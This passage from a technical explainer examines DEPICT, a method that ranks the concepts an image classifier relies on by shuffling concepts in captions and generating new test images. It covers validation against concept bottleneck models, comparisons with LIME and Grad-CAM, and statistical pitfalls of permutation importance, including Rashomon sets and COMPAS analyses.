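Similar scores on real and generated images do not prove that the model works in the same way on both. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares concept-importance scores computed with real images and with images from three generators, using an explanation method other than permutation importance. The average scores differ for some concepts, so generated images cannot be assumed to give the same results as real ones.

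Independent permutation requires that shuffling one concept leave the others in the images unchanged. To test this, the analyst runs the concept classifier on the reference set and the shuffled set, and scores both runs against the original concept labels. The table shows how much AUROC fell for the coloured shapes, in hundredths. Rows are the shuffled concepts, and columns are the concepts being detected.

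| Shuffled | Red circle | Green circle | Blue circle | Red rectangle | Green rectangle | Blue rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 2 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red rectangle | 0 | 2 | 1 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Green rectangle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Blue rectangle | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 43 |

The numbers on the diagonal should be large. After a shuffle, red circles appear in images chosen at random, so even a classifier that detects them perfectly will agree with the old labels only by chance. The classifier's AUROC for red circles fell by 0.46, from 0.97 on the reference set to 0.51. The number for blue circles is smaller, 39, only because the classifier was worse at detecting them in generated images before the shuffle. Its AUROC for them fell from 0.88 to 0.49, so the shuffle was just as complete.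 The numbers off the diagonal should be close to zero, and none is above 2.

The same test gives a less clear-cut result on photographs. The figures below are from the test set for a classifier that Jabbour and colleagues built to rely on people in the images. The AUROC after each shuffle is the reference value minus the reported drop.

| Shuffled concept | AUROC before | AUROC after, against the old labels |
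|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Bed | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Couch | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Remote control | 0.86 | 0.73 |

No shuffle changed the detection of any other concept by more than 0.05, so Jabbour and colleagues reasonably conclude that the permutation was independent. But the old labels for couches and remote controls were still partly predictable after those concepts had supposedly moved to random images. That information must have come from the rest of the caption, since the shuffled entry no longer contained it. Remote controls, for instance, tend to occur with televisions. The generator may have drawn them beside televisions even when the caption did not list them, which would mean the edit failed. Or the concept classifier may have inferred remote controls from televisions, in which case the edit could have worked perfectly.

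An analyst can check whether the generator followed the shuffled captions by scoring the concept classifier against the labels in those captions. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the generator ignored the entry, while a clearly higher one would show that it followed at least some of the edits. Looking at a sample of the images would also help.

### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

If the generated images don't reflect the changes in the captions, the performance drop understates how much the model relies on the concept. The chair model from the earlier example lost 40 points of accuracy when chairs moved freely. If only half of the caption changes appeared in the images and the rest of the images kept the original version, the drop would be 20 points. If none appeared, the drop would be zero even though the model used nothing but chairs. A zero drop is therefore evidence against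 reliance only if the concept classifier confirms that the concept changed.

Text left over from the original caption is one cause of failed edits. In a chest X-ray study, Jabbour and colleagues put the patient's age at the start of the radiologist's report and shuffled it there. They warn that if the report itself also mentions the original age, the generator may have difficulty making the change.

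Image generators also don't always follow the caption. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a 2025 survey, reports that they often ignore negation, so a caption with "no couch" may still produce a couch. The COCO captions avoid this problem by not mentioning absent objects. Generators can also leave out required objects, which *Training-Free Text-to-Image Compositional Food Generation via Prompt Grafting* (2026) lists among the core challenges of generating several objects in one image. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists wrong counts as another failure. If "2 person" produces three people, this affects a test of how many people there are, but not a test of whether any are present.

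Poor generated images lower the baseline AUROC before any concept is shuffled. This limits the possible drop, because a shuffle that removes all the useful information brings the AUROC down to about 0.5. For the classifier of cultural scenes, the largest expected drop was 0.24 on photographs but only 0.16 on generated images. Small drops are then harder to distinguish from random variation.

An unintended change in a second concept can produce a drop for a concept that the model does not use, as with neckties and facial hair. The concept classifier can reveal such a change only in concepts that it was trained to detect. The COCO concept classifier covered 80 kinds of object, which did not include carpets. If the generator placed a carpet under most of the couches it drew, shuffling couches would shuffle carpets as well. A target model that relied only on carpets would then perform worse,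 but the table of changes would show no unintended change. The risk was smaller in most of the COCO tests because those target models, unlike ordinary classifiers, were restricted by a bottleneck of 15 listed concepts.

### Requirements and costs

DEPICT needs a concept label for every test image, a concept classifier for the checks, and an image generator suited to the subject. COCO's official test images have no object labels, so Jabbour and colleagues set aside 10,000 labelled images from the training set for testing. For the generator, they trained Stable Diffusion on COCO for a further 1.34 million steps, with 64 images per step. The generated images were only 256 by 256 pixels.

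The number of images to generate grows with the number of concepts and the number of shuffles per concept. Testing 15 concepts with 25 shuffles each requires 375 shuffled test sets and one reference set, or 3.76 million images at 10,000 images per set. The images do not depend on the target model, so an analyst can reuse them to test other classifiers for the same task.

The method works with any classifier that accepts images and returns scores. It does not require access to the model's parameters, a concept layer, or outlines of the objects in the photographs. It can also test properties that cannot be outlined, such as a patient's age.

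## Tests on classifiers built to rely on known concepts

Analysts usually use DEPICT when nobody knows which concepts a classifier relies on, so they have nothing to check the result against. To test the method, Jabbour and colleagues built classifiers whose reliance they could work out exactly. Nearly all were concept bottleneck models whose final stage computes a weighted sum of the predicted concepts. DEPICT doesn't use these weights, so the researchers could compare its performance drops with them.

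### What counts as the right answer

A weight alone is an imperfect guide, because a concept that hardly varies from image to image can't change many answers. Jabbour and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight $w_j$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of that concept's predicted values on real images:

$$\beta_j = w_j\,\sigma_j$$

If the encoder outputs only yes or no, a concept it detects in half of the images has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it detects in a tenth of them has a standard deviation of 0.3. Multiplying weight by standard deviation then gives 0.3 both for the common concept with a weight of 0.6 and for the rare one with a weight of 1.0.

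Their second standard was the drop from shuffling each concept at the bottleneck, using predictions from the real images. This involves no generated images, so it shows what DEPICT would find if image generation introduced no errors.

They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the points on a graph lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Each point represented one concept in one model, and they pooled the points from all the models in a group.

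Jabbour and colleagues ran the same comparison for two popular explanation methods. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from the activations in a late layer of the network. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides different parts of an image and fits a simple model to find which parts most affect the classifier's output. Both mark areas of a single image, so the researchers had to convert them into a ranking of concepts. For each object in an image, they calculated overlap as the area that the object and the marked region shared, divided by the total area that the two covered. They then ranked the objects by their average overlap across the test set.

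### Shapes, single-concept models and ordinary scene classifiers

The easiest test used computer-generated images of six shapes: circles and rectangles in red, green and blue. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing, independently of the others. Jabbour and colleagues created 100 classification tasks, and for each task they gave every shape a random weight between 0 and 1. An image's score was the sum of the weights of its shapes, and its label was positive if the score was above the median.

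For example, the weights might be 0.9 for red circles, 0.2 for green circles, 0.5 for blue circles, 0.7 for red rectangles, 0.1 for green rectangles and 0.4 for blue rectangles. The median score is 1.4. An image with only a red circle and a red rectangle scores 1.6 and is positive, while an image with the other four shapes scores 1.2 and is negative. The target model predicted which shapes were present and applied the same weights to its predictions, so the researchers knew its whole mechanism. The generator often put the shapes in the wrong places, but this did not matter because the labels did not depend on position.

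The next test used COCO photographs and 15 classifiers that labeled scenes as homes or hotels. For each classifier, Jabbour and colleagues chose one object, such as a couch, and selected the images so that the object's presence matched the label exactly. This encouraged the classifier to rely heavily on that object, although it could also use the other 14 objects in its bottleneck. These models passed the check for effective generation, since none lost more than 0.09 in AUROC on generated images.

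The hardest test used the six scene classifiers discussed earlier, only three of which passed that check. Jabbour and colleagues trained them on the whole training set without steering them towards any object. Another neural network, rather than people, had labelled the scenes, so the classifiers were learning to reproduce its labels from a list of 15 objects.

The table gives the correlations with both standards. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling their results.

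| Target models | Standard | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shape models | Weights | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| 100 shape models | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.98) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| 15 single-concept models | Weights | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| 15 single-concept models | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.95) | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.10) |
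| 6 scene classifiers | Weights | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |
| 6 scene classifiers | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.49 (−0.01 to 0.79) | 0.30 (0.04 to 0.53) | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.50) |

(Readers who look up the paper will find that the captions of the two COCO figures name the bottleneck shuffle as the standard. The main text links the 0.73 and 0.35 to the weights, and gives 0.90 and 0.49 for the bottleneck shuffle.)

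DEPICT has the highest correlation in every row, but its correlation with either standard falls as the task becomes more realistic. Its lead over LIME is widest for the single-concept models and narrowest for the six scene classifiers, where the intervals for DEPICT's correlations include zero and overlap heavily with those for LIME and Grad-CAM. We therefore can't conclude from these results that DEPICT ranks concepts better than LIME, or even better than chance, for an ordinary scene classifier. Jabbour and colleagues give a single correlation for all six classifiers, so we also can't tell whether DEPICT did better on the three that passed the check.

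### What the gap between the standards reveals

DEPICT can rank concepts differently from the classifier's weights for two reasons. The generated images may not reproduce the effect of shuffling a concept directly in the bottleneck, and even the bottleneck shuffle may rank the concepts differently from the weights. Only the first problem lowers DEPICT's correlation with the bottleneck shuffle, so comparing that correlation with DEPICT's correlation with the weights helps to separate the two.

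For the shapes, the correlation of 0.98 means that shuffling captions and generating new images gave almost the same results as shuffling inside the model. Most of the remaining disagreement with the weights must come from permutation importance itself, because a performance drop is not simply proportional to a weight. Better images would therefore hardly have improved the result.

A rough calculation extends this to the photographs. If DEPICT's errors of generation are unrelated to the weights, then

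$$r(\text{DEPICT, weights}) = r(\text{DEPICT, bottleneck}) \times r(\text{bottleneck, weights})$$

Dividing the reported correlations gives an estimate of how well a clean shuffle would agree with the weights: 0.94 for the shapes, 0.81 for the single-concept models and 0.71 for the scene classifiers. The last figure is very uncertain because both correlations behind it have intervals that include zero. Still, the estimates suggest that for photographs, a perfect image generator would not make DEPICT's drops match the weights.

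Jabbour and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the generator, and point out that DEPICT's agreement with the weights fell along with its agreement with the bottleneck shuffle. This is plausible, but the generator did not draw the objects any worse for the scene classifiers than for the single-concept tests. The concept classifier lost at most 0.03 in AUROC on the scene classifiers' images, compared with up to 0.07 in those tests, yet DEPICT's correlation with the bottleneck shuffle fell from 0.90 to 0.49.

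The size of the drops is a better explanation. The single-concept model for couches had an AUROC of 0.86 on generated images, so shuffling couches could lower it by as much as 0.36 if the model used nothing else. The scene classifiers could rely on many objects. In Jabbour and colleagues' plots, the drops are all below 0.1 for the home or hotel and cultural classifiers, and below 0.04 for the workplace classifier. When the true differences between concepts are a few hundredths or less, small errors in the images can change the concepts' order.

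### How much a correlation says about the ranking

A correlation pooled over many models does not directly test how well DEPICT ranks the concepts within one model, which is its purpose. The problem is most serious for the single-concept models. Suppose that in each of 15 models the main concept has an importance of 1, while the other 14 have importances scattered between 0 and 0.2. A method that always found the main concept but put the other 14 in random order would still have a pooled correlation of about 0.94, which is higher than either of DEPICT's correlations for these models.

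The 0.73 and 0.90 are therefore evidence that DEPICT can find a dominant concept. Jabbour and colleagues report that it did so for these classifiers and also found that the other concepts mattered little. This result is valuable to anyone who suspects that a classifier depends on one object it should ignore, but it provides little evidence about whether DEPICT can rank the second most important concept above the fifth.

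The shape models test ordering better because their weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both sets of values followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.92 would mean that DEPICT ordered 87% of concept pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.35 would correspond to 61%, and guessing would get 50%. These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the difference, because neither set of values follows a bell curve exactly and a pair can combine concepts from different models.

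Jabbour and colleagues also used two measures that come closer to testing the order of the concepts. The first counts concepts with weights above a threshold as important and measures how well DEPICT's drops separate them from the rest. The second compares the *k* concepts with the largest weights with the *k* that DEPICT ranked highest. DEPICT did as well as or better than both heatmap methods at every threshold for the shapes, and better at most thresholds for the photographs. These results support the main finding, but chance agreement on the second measure rises with *k*. Two random lists of 10 objects out of 15 share two thirds of their entries on average, and two lists of all 15 always agree. A rank correlation calculated separately for each model would be easier to interpret.

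### Whether the comparison with heatmaps is fair

The poor correlations for Grad-CAM and LIME in the table are for a ranking that Jabbour and colleagues built from the marked areas, and their method favours large objects. Suppose a heatmap marks 40% of a photograph. A remote control covering 1% of the image and lying entirely inside the marked area gets an overlap of 1/40, or 2.5%. A couch covering 20% of the image, half of it inside the marked area, gets 10/50, or 20%. The couch would rank far above the remote control even if the model relied only on the remote control.

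The choice of threshold probably made this worse for Grad-CAM. Jabbour and colleagues treated every point above the lowest non-zero value as part of the marked area, so faint regions of the heatmap had the same weight as bright ones. The conversion also ignores absent objects. A classifier may classify a photograph as not a home because it contains no couch, but a heatmap has no couch to highlight. Shuffling captions tests this reliance because it adds couches to some images and removes them from others.

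LIME's correlation of 0.73 with the weights of the shape models shows that the conversion can work to some extent. On the single-concept photograph models, the correlation fell to 0.15. This could be due to the varied sizes of real objects, a weakness of LIME itself, or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these.

A comparison with other methods that score concepts would be more informative. Jabbour and colleagues write that no technique existed for ranking concepts across a whole data set for image models. However, Chen and colleagues' importance score, which shuffles an axis in a hidden layer, dates from 2020. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from 2018, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept direction across a set of images. Unlike DEPICT, both methods need access to the model's internals, but Jabbour and colleagues had that access in these experiments.

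### Models without a bottleneck

All 121 models in the table were concept bottleneck models, so the researchers knew their weights. Using DEPICT in practice would be harder, because an ordinary classifier can also use wallpaper, lighting or anything else that is not on the list of 15 objects.

Jabbour and colleagues therefore also trained single-concept models end to end, with one network learning to predict the answer directly from pixels. They selected the training images as before and reported results for three of these models, chosen at random. In all three, the intended object had significantly higher importance under DEPICT than the other 14.

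This is the most relevant evidence for black-box classifiers, but there is very little of it. The models have no concept weights, so nobody could calculate a correlation with the true reliance. The intended object perfectly predicted the label in the training data. This is a good reason to expect the network to rely on the object, but it does not prove that the network used it instead of something that usually appears with it, such as the carpet under a couch.

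Jabbour and colleagues did not repeat their checks for these models, reasoning that the models used the same data as the earlier ones. That reasoning holds for independent permutation, which depends on the images and the concept classifier, but effective generation also depends on the target model. A network that used fine texture to recognise homes could perform well on photographs and badly on images generated from a list of objects, even though a bottleneck model did well on both. An analyst should measure the AUROC on real and generated images again for each new classifier.

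### Removing concepts from photographs

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, published in May 2026, tested a related operation on ordinary classifiers. It paired 41 concepts with classes of photographs, such as dots with Dalmatians and grass with golf balls. The researchers asked an image model, GPT-Image-1, to remove the concept from each photograph and change as little else as possible. They then ran four widely used classifiers on the photographs before and after the edit.

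Two changes were recorded for each concept and classifier: the fall in the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, and the change in a concept-importance score from Visual-TCAV. This method estimates how much a concept contributed to a prediction from the network's activations and gradients. Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of values instead of the values themselves, was 0.656 between the two changes, so larger falls in probability tended to go with larger changes in the score.

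The researchers take this positive correlation as a sign that the edits removed the concepts. It supports that conclusion, but an edit that damages the rest of the picture could also produce it. If the model removes roundness from a photograph of a golf ball, little of the golf ball may remain. The probability of "golf ball" will fall, and the estimated contribution of roundness to that prediction will probably fall too.

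The 0.656 is not comparable to DEPICT's 0.92 or 0.35. Jabbour and colleagues compared performance drops with weights that they knew to be correct. The 2026 experiment compared changes in probability with the output of another explanation method, and nobody knew how much the classifiers relied on dots or grass. It also removed concepts instead of shuffling them. Removal tests whether the model still classifies a photograph of a Dalmatian correctly without its spots, whereas shuffling would also add spots to other animals and count the new mistakes.

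The same work gives more reason for caution about generated images. The researchers compared concept directions calculated from real images with those calculated from generated ones. For the three image generators, the average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions. Generated images of a concept also resembled each other more than real ones did. Unlike the generator in DEPICT, these generators had no further training on the relevant images, so the mismatch may be smaller when an analyst first adapts the generator to the data.

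### Later work

As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication of DEPICT or applied the method. The correlations in the table come from the team that developed it, which used one collection of photographs and one family of image generators.

Kazimi (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, uses a vision-language model to compile a hierarchy of concepts and a diffusion model to find which of them most affect a classifier's scores. For a classifier that estimates age, the method can identify beards in general and then compare particular styles. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that edits images to test specific hypotheses about a classifier and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. Both methods measure changes in scores rather than losses of performance across a shuffled test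 set, so their results neither confirm nor contradict DEPICT's.

Researchers who use permutation importance on images usually shuffle something simpler than a named concept. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of explanation methods in medical imaging, describes the typical choices as groups of pixels or features extracted from the image. For example, Cedro and Chlebus shuffled patches in the same year.

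## Why larger drops do not always mean more important concepts

Jabbour and colleagues present DEPICT as a way to rank concepts by their average performance drop. This ranking is right by definition if an analyst can cleanly shuffle every concept that the model uses and wants to know which concept's loss would reduce performance the most on this test set. For example, a developer of a concept bottleneck model could use the ranking to decide which concept detector to monitor most closely, because a detector that broke down and produced random outputs in the usual proportions would do the same damage as a shuffle.

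People often use "important" to mean, for example, how strongly the model responds to a concept when it is present, or how much the concept would matter at another hospital. Ranking concepts by performance drop can give the wrong order in these senses, even when each shuffle changes only the intended concept.

### Rare and common concepts

A linear model makes it possible to calculate what the size of a drop depends on. Suppose the model predicts an outcome *y* by adding up concept values $x_k$ with weights $w_k$, and let *r* be its error, the outcome minus the prediction. Shuffling concept *j* replaces $x_j$ with the value $x_j'$ from another image, which changes the error to $r + w_j(x_j - x_j')$. The average squared error then rises by

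$$E\big[(r + w_j(x_j - x_j'))^2\big] - E[r^2] = 2w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + 2w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, x_j)$$

The first term has a factor of 2 because shuffling removes the correct value and inserts an unrelated one, and each change adds the same variance. The second term is zero if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the concept, as they are on the training data after an ordinary least-squares fit. The rise is then 2 × weight² × variance.

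For a concept that is either present or absent, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of images that contain it. The table applies the formula to three invented concepts.

| Concept | Weight | Share of images | Variance | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| B | 1.0 | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The model responds equally strongly to A and B, but A scores about 5.3 times as high because shuffling changes A's value in half of the images on average, and B's in only 9.5%. C also ranks above B, although its presence changes a prediction half as much as B's does. This ranking is correct for the total performance drop on this test set, but misleading for a patient whose X-ray contains B.

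The rise also equals twice the square of the product of weight and standard deviation. Jabbour and colleagues used that product as the benchmark for their bottleneck models. In this simple case, the drops would rank the concepts in the same order as the benchmark, which would differ from their order by weight alone.

Fisher and colleagues find the same dependence on frequency in a medical setting, where the feature is whether a patient received a treatment. If every patient received it, exchanging treatment values between patients changes nothing, and model reliance is 1 however well the treatment works. They also give a general formula for a linear model with two features, which does not require the errors to be uncorrelated with either one. In the difference form, it is

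$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = 2w_1\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_1) - w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)\big]$$

If the two features are uncorrelated, only the first covariance remains, and the drop depends on both the weight and how well the concept predicts the outcome. If the concept is unrelated to the outcome in the test set, the drop is zero whatever the weight, as it was for the chair model when chairs were equally common in homes and other scenes.

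When the features are correlated, the weight on one affects the drop for the other. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, illustrate this with two standardised features that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 with the outcome. Suppose two models both give the second feature a weight of 0.5, but one ignores the first feature and the other gives it a weight of 0.2. By the formula, shuffling the second feature raises the squared error by 0.5 in the first model and by 0.4 in the other. The models are almost equally accurate, with squared errors of 0.75 and 0.73. (Redundant concepts can distort drops much more than this, as a later section explains.)

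### Decisions, scores and the choice of metric

A classifier usually turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose the score is 0.6*a* + 0.3*b*, where each variable is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not, and the model outputs "positive" when the score is above 0.5. The table describes a test set of 40 images, half of them positive.

| *a* | *b* | Score | Images | Positive images | Decision |
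|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 10 | 1 | Negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Negative |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 7 | Positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Positive |

The model is right about 32 of the 40 images, an accuracy of 80%. Shuffling *b* moves scores between 0.0 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.9, but never across 0.5, so no decision changes and the drop in accuracy is zero. The AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 because *b* helped rank positive images above negative ones within each half of the table. An analyst who measured only accuracy would conclude that the model ignored *b*.

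Moving the threshold to 0.7 changes the result again. The model now outputs "positive" only if both concepts are present, and its accuracy is 70%. Shuffling *b* lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 0, and shuffling *a* lowers it by 15 points instead of 30. The model's scores stay the same, so the drops in AUROC don't change.

An analyst should therefore choose the metric based on how people will use the model. If a hospital sends every patient above a fixed score for a scan, accuracy at that threshold is relevant, but the separate rates of missed cases and false alarms are better. If doctors read the X-rays in order of score, AUROC is more suitable.

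### Concepts that act together

Suppose the correct label is "positive" when an image contains *a* or *b* but not both. Each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the other, and the model applies the rule perfectly. Shuffling *a* reduces accuracy to about 50%, a drop of 50 points. Shuffling *b* alone, or both concepts together, causes the same drop. The two individual drops add up to 100 points, although the model was only 50 points better than chance. Its performance can't be divided between the concepts, because each is useless to the model without the other.

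In this example, *a* makes the image positive when *b* is absent and negative when *b* is present, so its average effect is zero. A method that measured only average effects would miss *a*. Fisher and colleagues note that a treatment with zero average effect can likewise matter for prediction if it helps some groups of patients more than others.

Even without such interactions, drops need not add up to the model's performance. In a well-fitted linear model with uncorrelated concepts, the rises in squared error add up to twice the variance the model explains, because of the factor of 2 in the formula above. This partly explains why the four drops in the earlier diabetes example added up to more than the model's R².

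Interactions can also reverse the effect of frequency. Suppose a model outputs "office" only if an image contains both a desk and a printer, and is always right. Desks appear in 50% of the images and printers in 10%, independently of each other. Shuffling the desk entries changes half of them, but a change affects the output only in the 10% of images with a printer, so accuracy drops by 5 points. Shuffling the printer entries changes 18% of them, and a change affects the output in the 50% of images with a desk, so accuracy drops by 9 points. The rarer concept has the larger drop, even though the model's rule treats both concepts the same way.

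### Random variation and uneven image quality

Two drops can differ by chance. Suppose two concepts have average drops in AUROC of 0.030 and 0.025 over 25 shuffles each, and the drops from single shuffles have a standard deviation of 0.01. Each average then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.002, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.003. The difference of 0.005 is less than twice that, so the true order could be the reverse. Differences this small are realistic, since all the drops for DEPICT's workplace classifier were below 0.04.

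More shuffles reduce this variation, but they don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test images. The chair model from the first example had an accuracy of 90% on 100 images and a drop of 40 points. Another 100 images from the same source would give a somewhat different accuracy, so the drop has a standard error of about 3 points however often the analyst shuffles. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.3 points.

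It is not always clear which kind of variation a published interval covers. Jabbour and colleagues report 95% intervals for the AUROC of an X-ray classifier that relied on patient age: 0.83 to 0.87 on generated images, and 0.59 to 0.59 after they shuffled age. The second interval is probably so narrow because it describes the average over 25 shuffles of the same patients and doesn't include how the result would vary with other patients.

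A ranking needs its own measure of uncertainty, because an interval around each drop does not directly give the range of ranks a concept could hold. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) calculates that range by testing every pair of features for a difference in average importance and counting the significant results for each feature. For example, if two of 15 concepts have significantly larger drops than couches and nine have significantly smaller ones, the method ranks couches somewhere from third to sixth.

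Fifteen concepts form 105 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% error rate would produce about five false differences even if all the concepts were equally important. The method avoids this problem by setting its intervals so that they hold for all the ranks at once. Its developers also tried a simpler approach that resamples the data, ranks the features each time and reports the spread of the ranks, but these intervals did not cover the true ranks.

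None of these calculations corrects for a generator that draws some concepts better than others. Suppose shuffling would lower performance by 20 points for couches and 30 points for remote controls if the generator made every caption change. If it makes 90% of the changes for couches but only half of those for remote controls, and the failures are random, the measured drops will be about 18 and 15 points. Couches then appear to matter more, and extra shuffles will only make the wrong order look more certain. An analyst could use the concept classifier to estimate the share of changes that succeeded and divide each drop by it, which would restore 20 and 30 here. This correction is rough, and it fails if the generator's mistakes are concentrated in certain images, such as those with a television, where the remote control may matter more or less than usual.

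### Comparing drops between models and test sets

In their X-ray study, Jabbour and colleagues trained three classifiers, one to rely on body mass index (BMI), one on age and one on sex. The table gives each classifier's AUROC on generated images before and after the researchers shuffled the concept it was trained to use.

| Concept | Before | After | Drop | Largest drop before reaching chance | Share of that drop |
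|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 57% |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 94% |

The drops for BMI and age are almost equal, but the age classifier had less performance to lose and lost a larger share of it. Dividing by the largest possible drop accounts for the different starting points, but the concepts still can't be ranked against each other, because each row describes a different model. An analyst would have to shuffle both concepts in the same classifier to find out whether it relies more on age than on BMI. The result would still leave out any concept that was not on the list.

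Changing the test set can affect the drop as much as changing the model. In the original chair example, half of the images showed homes, and the drop was 40 points. Suppose a second test set contains 10 homes and 90 other scenes, with chairs in 9 of the homes and 9 of the other scenes. The chair model again classifies 90% of the images correctly, but after a shuffle it still classifies 75.6% correctly, because most images have no chair and are not homes. The drop is only 14.4 points. AUROC would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 on both test sets, so it is better for comparing sets with different proportions of positive cases.

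When a model predicts a quantity, a concept's measured importance can depend even on the unit of the prediction. For example, switching a model that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray from years to months makes every rise in squared error 144 times as large. Dong and Rudin prove that in linear models, multiplying the outcome by *t* multiplies each feature's importance by *t*², while changing a feature's units has no effect. Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio form so that results could be compared across problems with different outcome scales.

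### Other models that predict equally well

Many models can predict about equally well while using different information, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. An analyst who only wants to know about one deployed classifier can ignore this, but it matters when a company retrains its classifier or when someone concludes from one model's ranking that a concept is important for the task itself.

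A Rashomon set contains all the models in a class *F* whose expected loss is no more than a chosen amount ε above that of a reference model:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : e_{\text{orig}}(f) \le e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

Model class reliance, which the first section introduced, is the range of reliance within this set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\Big]$$

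Fisher and colleagues calculated these ranges for COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they fitted their own models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set ε at about 10% of the loss. Among the models that passed, reliance on race and sex together ran from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior convictions and the type of charge ran from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so all these models relied more on the second group. This is much stronger evidence for an order than a single model could provide, but it is not conclusive, because the 95% intervals that allow for sampling error overlap slightly (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96).

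Other rankings are less stable. Dong and Rudin used records of 7,214 defendants from the same county to predict who would reoffend within two years. Among the good logistic regression models (linear models that predict a probability), the highest reliance on race was about 1.05. In models close to that limit, reliance on prior criminal history ranged from 1.025 to 1.075, so race ranked above criminal history in some of them and below it in others. The models that relied most on criminal history, with values near 1.13, relied less on race. The ranking also changed with the type of model. Gender was the least important of the four features compared in logistic regression, but more important than age in decision trees.

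Even when ranges overlap, there may be no good model that reverses the order. A second data set in the same work illustrates this. The task was to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. The table gives the model reliance for the four most important features.

| Feature | Range among good models | Most accurate model | Model that relies least on "no urgent destination" |
|---|---|---|---|
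| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 to 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| No urgent destination | 1.06 to 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Shop in the same direction | 1.03 to 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 to 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Never drinking coffee ranks first in every good model, because its lowest importance is above the highest importance of any other feature. The ranges for the second and third features overlap, but the lowest value of one and the highest value of the other can come from different models. Even in the model that relies least on the lack of an urgent destination, that feature still ranks second, with an importance of 1.06 compared with 1.05 for the third feature. An analyst has to compare two concepts within each model to find out whether they ever change places, which is why Dong and Rudin plot the importances of pairs of features against each other.

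They also tested image models, passing 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs through VGG16, a pretrained image network, and fitting logistic regression models to 61 of its features. They then sampled 417 models with nearly equal performance and found that these relied to different degrees on the four most important features. When they altered a photograph to make each of four representative models more confident that it showed a dog, the changes for two models added something like a dog's head above the animal's body, and those for the other two added an eye. The features had no names, so the experiment does not rank recognisable concepts. But it suggests that image classifiers with similar accuracy can use different information, and that analysts should repeat the permutation test after retraining.

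The range of reliance across good models can depend on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 samples with replacement from a data set of 124 cases and found all the good decision trees for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. For one feature, reliance, measured as a difference so that 0 means none, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher with only the first sample would have concluded that good models could do without the feature, while a researcher with only the second would have concluded that all of them needed it.

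Donnelly and colleagues therefore calculate how importance is distributed among the good models in each new sample and average the distributions over all samples. In tests on simulated data with random noise, they scored how much the importance ranges from independent data sets overlapped, with 1 meaning identical ranges. Their method had a median score of 0.69, while the two earlier methods, model class reliance and Dong and Rudin's, scored below 0.55.

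The method requires a class of models whose whole Rashomon set can be computed, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and some closely related models. Deep image networks are far outside that class. But the final stage of a concept bottleneck model can belong to it, so an analyst could fit many alternative final stages to the same concept predictions and check whether the importance ranking of the concepts stays the same.

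## Chest X-rays: reliance on age, sex and body mass, direct or indirect

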